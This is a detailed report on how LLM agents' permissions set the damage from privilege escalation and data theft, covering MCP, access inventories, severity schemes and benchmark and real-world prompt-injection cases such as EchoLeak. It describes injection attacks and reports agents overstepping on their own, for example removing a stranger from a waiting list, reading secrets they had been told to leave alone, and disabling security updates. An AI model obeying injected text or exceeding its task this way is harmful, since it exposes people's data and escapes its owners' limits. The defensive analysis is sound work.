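# Privilege escalation and data theft through LLM agents: how permissions set the damage

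## How an LLM agent's access can be misused

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before its next step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that opens a file, sends an email or runs a command. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, write software and approve purchases. These tasks require access, which an agent usually borrows from a person or a service account. If someone misleads the agent, or it goes beyond its task on its own, it can do whatever that access allows.

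Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list this risk first in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce," they write. They advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

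### From request to action

A chatbot answers and stops. An agent keeps going. The user makes a request, and the model works out a plan and emits a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and supplies its parameters (for a mail, the recipient, subject and text). Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model reads the longer text and picks the next call. In simplified notation, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop as a function:

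agent(c, E) = (A, r)

Here c is the text so far, E is the newest input (a user's query, a tool's result or a retrieved document), A is the set of actions the model takes, and r is its reply in words. The actions produce new results, which are added to the text, and the function runs again. The round ends when A is empty.

No one writes an LLM agent's sequence of calls in advance, so a reviewer can't list its steps by reading the code, as they could for a payroll program. The steps depend on what the model reads as it works, which, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, includes text from untrusted sources such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Many agents also split a task into parts and delegate them to other agents, which may delegate again. Each delegation passes on authority, and something can go wrong at every step.

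### What the model reads, and whose keys it holds

The agent context is the text the model works from at a given moment. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation, the list of available tools, retrieved documents and any memories from earlier sessions. Outsiders often write the tool list, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, and Anthropic lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

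The protocol has three parts: a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs. It creates internal clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and each server offers tools or data. A client fetches the list of tools its server declares. The host then places the tools' names and descriptions in the system prompt, according to *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). When the model picks a tool, the server runs it and the response also enters the context.

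Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host enforces consent. These rules keep servers apart, but they don't separate the text that the host gathers into one context, where a sentence from a weather service can sit a few lines from the description of a payment tool.

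For credentials, MCP relies mainly on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without handing over the password. The program receives a token, which the service accepts as proof of permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats acting "on behalf of" a user as a problem that still needs work.

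An agent that acts for a user can typically open whatever the user can, including folders the user has forgotten about. An agent with its own service account has the rights an administrator once gave it, which may exceed those of the person making the request. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and a mail assistant with write access to any inbox. The useful measure is effective access, which covers everything an agent can reach, including through inherited rights and stray credentials, whether or not its owner intended it.

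In both arrangements, the mail server checks whether the token permits sending, but it cannot check whether anyone asked for this particular email.

### Why a document can redirect an agent

Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly built site runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and treat anything a visitor types only as a value.

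*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The operator's rules, the user's request and the text of an attachment all arrive as tokens, and the model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the operator's wording or by putting markers around outside content. These measures don't create an inherent separation, so David C recommends planning for the attacks that get through.

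In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate managed this without ever accessing the recruiter's system. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

An attacker who misuses an LLM agent can cause harmful actions, not just the bad answers a chatbot might give. David C describes the worst case as whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the tools. The attacker does not need to steal a password, because the model chooses which tools to call and which data to fetch based on the text in its context. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protections for agents, therefore locates the weakness in the meaning of that text rather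 than in the login. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of agents through their tools still dominate the field.

### Privilege escalation, before agents and with them

In classic computing, privilege escalation means gaining rights one was not given. In vertical escalation, an ordinary user exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers. In horizontal escalation, the user stays at the same level but gains access to what belongs to someone else, as when one bank customer gets into another's account.

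A third form needs no bug in the usual sense. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower ones tricks into using them. The textbook case is a compiler on a commercial timesharing computer. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. One user, who had no right to write in that folder, named the billing file as the output file. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

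Ji and colleagues describe two ways phone apps can get around permission limits. In the first, an Android app without location permission obtains the phone's location through the settings app. In the second, called collusion, one app can read mail credentials and another can reach the internet, so together they can leak credentials that neither could leak alone. An LLM agent with both a reading tool and a sending tool can leak data by itself.

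David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could have fixed the compiler in the original confused deputy example, for instance by making it open each output file with the user's rights instead of its own. Developers can likewise limit an agent to its user's rights, but that does not help when the misleading text comes from a document the user was entitled to open.

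Ji and colleagues base their definition of privilege escalation in agents on least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An agent's action is a privilege escalation if, at any point in the round, it falls outside the minimal set of actions required to fulfil the user's request. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with all their arguments.

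Suppose an agent can read files and send mail, and a user asks it to summarise a sales report in a shared folder. T contains one action, reading that report. The agent reads it, writes the summary, and then mails the summary to a colleague whom the report lists as a contact. The mail harms nobody, but it is still an escalation because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had asked the agent to mail the summary to Anna, T would also contain a mail to Anna, but adding a second recipient would fall outside T.

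No permission check would have caught the mail, because the agent used a permission it already had to do something nobody requested. This is the main difference from privilege escalation in the classic sense, which means exceeding limits set by an administrator. Here the limits depend on the task, so they change with every request.

An agent's credentials must permit every action its task needs, or the task fails. Any other actions they permit can be misused. In the example, these include accessing every other file in the folder and sending mail to anyone. An organisation has little influence over which actions a task needs, since that depends on what people ask for, but it can reduce what the credentials permit.

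T is rarely known in advance. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that someone with perfect knowledge of the request would have to state it. If an agent opens last quarter's report to explain a drop in sales, some users would call that diligence and others would call it snooping. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent should infer helpful steps but "should not invent new authority", a distinction that is hard to draw when a request is ambiguous. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

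The definition is also strict enough to count a needless folder listing as an escalation, just like a leaked customer file, so it does not measure severity. It works best in a test, where the designer chooses the task and can write down T. A live system mostly has to rely on permissions that someone set before the request arrived.

### Three causes

An action outside T can come about in different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

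Sometimes an outsider misleads the agent through content its tools fetch, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, even though the tools themselves work correctly. A legitimate user with few permissions can also mislead an agent that has many. The six agencies imagine a patching agent with write access across a company's machines. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Ji and colleagues built a working example in a smart home, where one agent read guests' messages and also controlled the front door. They found it feasible for a guest's message to get the agent to open the door, even when the model had been fine-tuned to resist such instructions.

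In other cases a tool or component is itself malicious. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who runs an MCP server and publishes its tools on a public platform. The attacker does not control the model but writes each tool's name, description, parameters and responses. Since descriptions enter the context when the host loads the tool list, a malicious tool can influence the agent before the agent calls it. An attacker can also compromise a legitimate tool. In another of the agencies' scenarios, this is a minor tool connected to a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the audit log as routine work by a trusted agent.

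An agent can also overstep without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes to reserve places further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. However the assistant did it, the booking system accepted a change to a stranger's booking. Three months earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had warned of this kind of behaviour, giving the example of an agent that must maximise a server's uptime and so switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

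Ji and colleagues leave much of this out of their threat model by assuming that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents do not escalate without hostile input. These are reasonable limits for a paper, but anyone judging a real deployment also has to consider the causes they exclude, since the gym assistant's removal of another customer fits the definition of escalation.

A filter for hidden instructions would have found nothing in the gym case. Vetting suppliers keeps out some malicious tools, but a legitimate mail tool can still fetch a malicious email. Narrower permissions limit the damage from all three causes, though an agent can still misuse the access it still has.

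### Six harms

The harms in the table below are the six attack goals of the MCP Security Bench, a test suite that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025. Their definitions here are somewhat broader than the tests, to cover real incidents too.

| Harm | Definition |
|---|---|
| Remote control | An outsider gains the ability to operate the agent's machine or account from elsewhere. |
| Personal data theft | Information about an identifiable person reaches someone with no right to it. |
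| Modification of sensitive data | The agent changes or deletes important records without authority. |
| Process compromise | The agent stops or disrupts programs running on a computer. |
| Context theft | The system prompt, conversation, tool list, retrieved documents or memories reach an outsider. |
| Leakage of private model data | Non-public facts about the model, from its identity and settings to its weights, reach an outsider. |

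Three of these harms, the two thefts and the leakage of model data, involve exfiltration, or moving data to a place or person not authorised to have it. Exfiltration requires an exit channel, which is any route for data to leave the agent's environment, such as mail, a web request or a shared file. An agent that can read a secret but has no exit channel can still misuse the secret locally, but cannot send it outside.

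The benchmark used simplified versions of real attacks. Personal data theft counted as successful if the agent copied a phone number into a file the attacker chose, modification if a stored phone number changed, and context theft if the agent saved the names of its tools. Copying a number into a local file doesn't complete a theft, because the number hasn't left the machine. Still, the tests ran real tools, and the attacks succeeded about 40 percent of the time on average across ten models.

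The agents in those tests had ordinary permissions. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent two general-purpose servers, one for files and one for working on the computer, and the tests for the first five harms needed only the kinds of access such servers provide. Leaking model data required even less access. One tool had an unnecessary parameter for the model's name, and the agent filled it in. No file permission would have stopped this, because the data left in the tool call itself.

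## Listing an agent's access and rating the damage it could do

Listing what each everyday tool in the MCP Security Bench lets an agent do reveals dangers that the tools' names alone would not. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, counts the lack of such an inventory as a risk in itself, because an organisation that doesn't know its agents' tools and permissions can't judge its exposure or enforce limits.

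### Read, change, run, send

The inventory should list each action an agent can take, grouped under four verbs, because a list of products is too coarse. "Connected to the mail system" could mean that an agent can search old messages or that it can send new ones in the managing director's name. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action the service offers.

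Mailboxes, folders, databases and web pages go under "read". It helps to note who can write to each one, since those people can put text in front of the agent. Anyone can write to a customer-support inbox, for example, while perhaps two people can edit the payroll file.

"Change" covers whatever the agent can create, edit or delete, and whether someone could restore the old version. The category includes calendar entries and sharing settings as well as databases.

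"Run" covers programs and scripts. A command line, the text interface for operating a computer directly, needs an entry under all four verbs because it can open and alter files, stop other programs and, where the network allows, send data. OpenAI's guide adds that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass controls on the agent's other tools.

"Send" access is the easiest to undercount. Besides the obvious channels, mail and chat, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link the agent offers its user to click. Google's *Focus on Agents* adds documents that the agent creates and then shares. A tool that fetches web pages belongs under "send" as well as "read", because each fetch sends a request to whoever runs the site and can carry data out.

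OpenAI's checklist also includes an accountable owner and a business purpose for each agent. The owner will have to revisit the list, since a read-only connector may gain a write action in its next update. OpenAI advises blocking new write actions until the owner has reviewed them.

### Inherited rights, stray passwords and old memories

A list of an agent's tools understates what it can access, and much of the additional access comes from the user's permissions. *Security threats in agentic systems*, documentation from the software-hosting company GitLab, shows how the same employee's agent can have different access in different parts of one product. When the employee starts an automated job on GitLab's servers, the agent gets the employee's access within one top-level group of projects, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) blocks outside communication. In the web chat, the agent can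 open everything on GitLab that the employee can, including public projects the employee doesn't belong to. In the code editor on the employee's own computer, it also gets the local working folder and an unrestricted network connection. An inventory entry that reads "GitLab agent, employee's permissions" wouldn't distinguish between these three cases.

Credentials stored in files are harder to list, because nobody granted them to the agent. If an agent can open a file that holds a database password and has a way to use that password, the database belongs in the inventory too. At the software firm PocketOS, a coding agent found a long-lived token in a file unrelated to its task, according to NHIMG's *ai agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access*.

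A case that came to light in November 2026 involved an AI coding assistant with very ordinary access. Udinmwen (2026) reported in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* that the assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's variables, the named settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. This exposed HR tokens and live passwords for production systems (those in real use). The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

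Read access to the developer's machine made the leak possible. A review might need one or two settings from a configuration file, but this assistant could read them all. The account warrants some caution. TechRadar tagged the story with the name of NordLayer, a security vendor, so it may come from a company selling a remedy. According to the headline, the assistant admitted the leak, but a model's description of its own earlier sessions is weaker evidence than a log.

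An inventory of an agent's access should include every file the software doesn't block it from reading, even if the prompt forbids it. *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude through the code editor Cursor. His written instructions told it not to read the file with his development secrets, but it read the file anyway. This is a single anecdote, but it is enough to show that an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay out of a file it can open.

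Security staff already think about people this way. In *AI Insider Threat*, written for the security vendor GitGuardian, McDaniel (2026) points out that CISA, NIST and CERT, three American authorities on computer security, define insider threats by access, not intent. Staff can likewise list what the coding assistant could open without first settling what it was "trying" to do.

Agents can also leave credentials in new places. When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it saves the command in a file on the developer's machine, including any password the command contains. Many developers then published these files along with their code. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security vendor Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, or project folders.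 InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives Apiiro's figures as 1,122 secrets in the local approval files and another 1,160 in older versions, shared settings and chat transcripts. These add up to 2,282, so the two totals must have been counted somewhat differently. A saved approval can therefore need two lines in the inventory, one for the standing permission and one for the password inside it.

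The list should also include stored memories. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may still hold a client's bank details months after the task that needed them. Google also warns that malicious text in memory can affect later sessions, and that poor separation can expose one user's memories to another. The system prompt needs to be checked for secrets too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* advises treating prompts as text that outsiders may recover, since access rules on documents don't protect a secret written in the prompt itself.

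### Striking out what the task does not need

Once the list is complete, the owner can compare it with the minimal set of actions the agent needs for its work, the standard used by Ji and colleagues. Any access outside that set is a candidate for removal. Some entries are easy to remove. For example, a code-review agent should not need a command line, as GitLab's documentation points out.

Some permissions that the task doesn't need come with a tool that it does need. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The payment system may accept both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal signs a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. Removing "payments" from the agent's access would also stop it from paying invoices, so the entry has to be narrower, such as "pay approved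 invoices", and exclude new commitments.

An agent's permissions are harder to limit when it does many tasks. If the permissions never change, they have to cover every action that any of its tasks requires, though each task uses only some of them. Suppose twenty tasks need 30 permissions between them and a typical task needs three. During a typical task, the agent holds ten times the permissions it needs, and each added task that requires new permissions widens the gap. This is why Google treats least privilege as an upper bound and wants an agent's privileges to adapt to each request.

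It would help owners to know how many of an agent's permissions normally go unused, but public figures are hard to find, both for MCP tools and for companies' agents as a whole. Security vendors have mostly counted credentials that developers left in agents' settings. *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year*, by Stocks, reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. Another vendor study, Radware's *The New .env*, looked at the files in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation, which suggests that developers put information in an agent's instructions that they would keep out of documentation written for people.

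Judging by these counts, stray credentials seem common enough to justify searching for them. The counts don't measure what share of an agent's permissions is idle, and they come from public code, where companies keep little of their internal work. The vendors also sell products that find such credentials.

A company can measure surplus permissions from its logs. If G is the set of permissions an agent holds and U is the set it used over some period, the unused share is 1 − |U|/|G|. An agent that holds 40 permissions and used ten last quarter has an unused share of 75 percent. Some of the unused permissions may still be needed, because one that sat idle all spring may be essential at year-end. Assuming that every used permission is needed is a worse mistake. A log would have classed the access of the assistant that read every variable on the computer as active, and only a comparison with the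 task would have shown that the review didn't require it.

### How the severity schemes differ

Once the list is as short as possible, someone has to judge the risk of the access that remains. The best-known test is Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the agent then has no secret to steal, never meets the attacker's text or can't send the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

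Those fixes don't help a user who builds an agent from several vendors' tools, which MCP makes easy, because no single vendor sees the combination. Even one tool can combine risky permissions. GitHub's own MCP server could access private repositories, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can file.

The trifecta is useful because anyone with an inventory can apply it in a minute. But it covers only theft, so an agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the customer database passes if it has no way to send data out. It also assumes an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, a vendor study from September 2026, found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations, after coding agents had posted screenshots of unreleased work for review. No outsider had misled the agents; access to private data and a way to send it out were enough.

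Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and repairs its largest gap. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a record or a setting, so the rule now covers destruction as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should not run unsupervised. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A developer could make it comply by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, keeping real data away from it, or having a person check each draft to a new recipient. The rule also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, it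 could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

This assessment depends on where a session ends. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context, but a memory store can carry untrustworthy text from one session into the next. An agent with stored memories may therefore process untrustworthy input even in a session where it reads nothing new from outside.

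The rule is also weak on accidents. One of Meta's own examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems with little human intervention. It satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted material, but it could still delete the wrong thing. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats it does not cover. The accompanying diagram, however, labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, another security vendor, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, and a test built around prompt injection isn't designed to catch those.

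The word "trifecta" also now has more than one meaning. GitLab's documentation uses Willison's term but replaces external communication with "autonomous action without approval", which includes deleting things. Two assessors can both report that an agent avoids the lethal trifecta and mean different things, so an assessment should state its three conditions.

OWASP's work is broader. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which it describes as the work of hundreds of experts. Its scoring project, AIVSS, has a separate list of ten core risks, which experts ranked from most to least severe. Tool misuse comes first, access control violations second, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. The categories overlap on purpose, so prompt injection, the subject of much of the research, also falls under tool misuse, where OWASP lists hidden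 prompts among the causes. The tool misuse entry also covers honest mistakes, such as an agent that takes a request to clear a cache (a store of temporary files) as an order to delete everything on the disk.

AIVSS then gives the risk a numerical score. According to the security vendor Spektion, it starts from a score between 0 and 10 under CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and adjusts it for ten factors that make an agent more dangerous. The organisation that runs the agent scores those factors itself. Spektion says the method depends on a published entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. That would exclude the assistant that read every variable, because its software allows it to do so. The method may depend less on CVE than Spektion suggests, because OWASP also scores its own ten categories in its document, and these are far more general than catalogue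 entries. Even so, the base score measures the severity of a flaw and doesn't account for how many customer records the flaw could expose.

OpenAI's guide takes a more useful approach for a single deployment, though it offers no scale. It separates an agent's reachable surface (the data, actions and destinations it can reach) from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible with working controls in place. A third measure, the maximum completed effect, is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make a decision. This measure applies to theft, destruction and error alike. Two assessors could easily disagree about what that effect is, but their disagreement would be about a specific event.

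### An office assistant in three versions

The firm and the ratings in this example are invented. A 40-person firm uses an LLM office assistant to brief staff before client calls. The assistant runs on each employee's laptop under that employee's account. The firm's 12,000 customer records are in shared folders that every employee can open and edit.

Version A reads mail and files and shows its answers as plain text on the screen. Version B can also use the web and send mail. Version C has all of this plus file editing and a command line. Nobody approves individual actions. The firm rents its model from a provider, and its ordinary employees can't administer the servers.

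An employee who takes eight calls a day needs eight customer records, fewer than one in a thousand of those the assistant can open. The inventory also includes an old spreadsheet of passwords in a shared folder. Version A can read it, version B could email it to someone, and version C could try the passwords.

The ratings below describe how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. "Low" means the tools offer no direct way to cause the harm, or the harm would be trivial. "Medium" means the harm stays within one mailbox, one laptop or one employee's sessions. "High" means it reaches the firm's shared records.

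| Harm | Version A | Version B | Version C | Permission that moves the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Low | Medium | High | Sending mail lets an outsider act through one mailbox. The command line extends this to the laptop and the shared folders. |
| Personal data theft | Low | High | High | Sending mail or web access gives 12,000 readable records a way out. |
| Modification of sensitive data | Low | Low | High | File editing reaches the shared records, as does the command line. |
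| Process compromise | Low | Low | Medium | The command line can stop programs on the laptop. |
| Context theft | Low | Medium | Medium | Sending mail or web access gives a session's text a way out. The command line adds saved transcripts, still from one employee. |
| Leakage of private model data | Low | Low | Low | None. Version B has an exit, but the firm holds only the model's name and settings, and the provider keeps the weights. |

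The table suggests that the severity of an agent's unintended actions can jump with one added permission, whereas Google's guide says it is "directly proportional to the agent's capabilities". Version A could already read every customer record, but its rating for personal data theft was low. Adding the ability to send mail, which seems minor, raised the rating to high, and adding the much more powerful command line didn't change it. Rating each permission separately would miss this jump because the risk depends on how permissions combine.

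Version B could leak the whole customer list even without an attacker. Google mentions an agent that emails the wrong "Mike", and Version B could make the same mistake when sending the list.

The trifecta and the Rule of Two both pass version A, which meets only two of their three conditions, and flag version B. Neither distinguishes B from C, although only C can overwrite the firm's records. They give different results for a fourth version that only adds file editing to A's access. The trifecta passes it, provided no outsider can open the shared folders. The Rule of Two flags it, and the table would rate modification of sensitive data as high. If Spektion is right about the catalogue entry, AIVSS couldn't score any of the versions, because every tool works as its maker intended.

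Version A's low ratings depend on easily overlooked details. If its window loaded images from the web, it would have an exit channel, and its rating for personal data theft would match version B's. Ratings depend just as much on the user's account. If the firm's IT administrator used version C, it could stop programs on the servers as well as on a laptop, and its rating for process compromise would rise to high with no change to the assistant itself. An assistant with low ratings can still do harm, because a misleading email can produce a misleading briefing for an employee to act on.

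Suppose the firm keeps version B but requires an employee to approve every message to an outside address. The assistant could still disclose personal data through the web. OpenAI warns that requiring approval for one sending action doesn't prevent disclosure by another permitted route. The rating for personal data theft therefore stays high until the firm also restricts the assistant's web access.

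## Personal data theft

To steal personal data, an attacker needs only an agent that can read the data and send it out, which is why version B of the office assistant could leak the whole customer list.

The exit channel can be the agent's own answer. For example, a customer-service agent that can open every account and talks to anyone who visits the website may reveal account data in the chat window to someone with no right to see it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) call this direct output leakage in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data. Companies' output filters mostly target this kind of leak, and they miss data that leaves by other routes.

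### One record, one mailbox, one company

An agent's read access limits how much personal data an attack can expose, so the same misleading email could cause a small loss or a large one. If a bank's agent can look up only the customer who has logged in, a successful attack exposes only that customer's data. An agent connected to a mailbox can expose data about the mailbox's owner and everyone who has written to them, perhaps over many years. An agent that searches a company's whole document store can expose whatever the employee's account can open.

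How a company stores its data also affects how much an agent can expose. A database administrator can restrict access by row and column, and so limit an agent to one customer's records. Files usually have no such internal restrictions, and Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent can read in full any file it can open. If someone exports the customer table to a spreadsheet in a shared folder, an agent with access to that folder can read every row, even if the database limited it to one customer's.

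The loss also depends on whether an attacker can get only the data the agent has already read for its task or can make the agent search for more. In the first case, a narrow task limits the loss. In the second, the agent's effective access sets the limit, however narrow the task. Laboratory tests of personal data leakage have mostly measured the first case, while the flaws researchers found in Microsoft's and Atlassian's products involved the second.

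### What banking agents gave away

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agent security, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office, a chat workspace, a travel service and a bank. In the bank setting, the agent has 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as handling transactions and summarising statements. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to measure how often planted instructions made an agent disclose personal data it had seen during its task.

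Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-4, were tested against four versions of the attack. One version targeted ordinary personal data, such as an account balance and an address. Another targeted the password alone, and the remaining two targeted it along with one or two other items.

The attacks succeeded about 20 percent of the time against most models and about 40 percent against Llama-4, but success varied widely with the kind of data targeted. When an attack targeted only ordinary data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed it in 93 percent of cases and Llama-4 in 55 percent. Llama-4 was the only model that ever disclosed the password when an attack targeted nothing else.

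When an attack asked for a password along with other personal data, the agent often withheld the password but disclosed the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues counted this as a success for the attacker because personal data still leaked, and they counted leaked passwords separately. When the attack asked for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in 2. When it asked for the password and two other items, four of the six models leaked the password at least once, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. This reversal suggests that 16 tasks are too few to rank the models.

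The researchers think safety training probably explains why most models didn't reveal passwords. If so, the training protects the data that is easiest to replace. A bank can reset a leaked password in minutes, but its customer can't easily change a home address and can't change a payment history at all.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks of their own, covering more than 30 types of personal data, and ran all 48 with GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time. They worked best when the agent was looking up account information, managing profiles or handling security alerts, and less well during transfers and payments. This is probably because a request for personal data stands out less when the agent's task is to fetch personal data. If so, the agents that most need access to such data are also the easiest to trick into disclosing it.

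Repeating the user's request after every tool call stopped all the attacks on the original 16 tasks but was much less effective on the larger set. Restricting the agent to the tools its task needed worked more consistently. The attack success rate was 3.1 percent on the original tasks and close to zero on the larger set, though the agent completed less work.

The study is a limited guide to real banks. Its customers are fictional, and it assumes an attacker who knows more about the system than most outsiders would. An attack counted as successful if the agent obeyed the planted instruction and disclosed data. In the sample replies, the agent states the customer's balance and city, but that reply would still have to reach the attacker.

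### Results for newer models

All six models are now old. Several 2026 studies also used AgentDojo, but with its standard attack goals, such as payments to the attacker, instead of the requests for personal data.

In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on the banking agent succeeded 43.1 percent of the time with the older GPT-4.1, and never succeeded when a system outside the model enforced security rules. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that attacks on the newer GPT-5.5 succeeded 50.7 percent of the time across all four settings, and 2.5 percent of the time with enforced rules.

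*aiAuthZ* (2026), by contrast, reports no successful attacks on the banking agent with either of two 2026 models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash, when the agent had no added defence. With a defence that marks outside content as untrusted, two of 20 attacks succeeded against one of the models. Each condition covered only 20 pairs of task and attack, so even the zero is a rough estimate. If the true success rate were 14 percent and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would still produce no successes about 5 percent of the time.

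Even a carefully measured attack success rate of zero may not hold in another test. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a setup that let no attacks through in the paper's own tests, because the model refused them, but let through 1.9 percent in AgentDojo's full banking suite.

*FraudBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring personal data theft. It tests banking agents against simulated customers who attempt fraud, and includes nine tests of data exfiltration. Four models scored between five and eight out of nine for security on these tests, which would mean that one to four attacks worked against each. The results are preliminary because each model had one attempt at each task and another language model graded the outcome.

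These rates range from zero to about half and seem to depend at least as much on the attack as on the model's age, so none of them is a reliable estimate for a particular deployment. The new AgentDojo results also don't show whether current models still leak addresses but not passwords.

### Demonstrations and a real leak

Researchers have shown that products in everyday use could leak personal data on a much larger scale than in the banking tests. In January 2025, the security start-up Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could email an employee and cause Copilot to send internal data out of the company, without the employee clicking anything. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could have reached emails,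 spreadsheets and chats. Willison (2025) noted at the time that Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The work took five months. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, then found more security issues in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very long for a flaw of this kind, and that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting it.

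Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

In 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar flaw in Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, which many companies use to track work and store internal documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the demonstration, which sent work tickets and documents to an outside website without requiring anyone's approval. PromptArmor says the flaw also exposed anything else Rovo could read, including data from other connected services.

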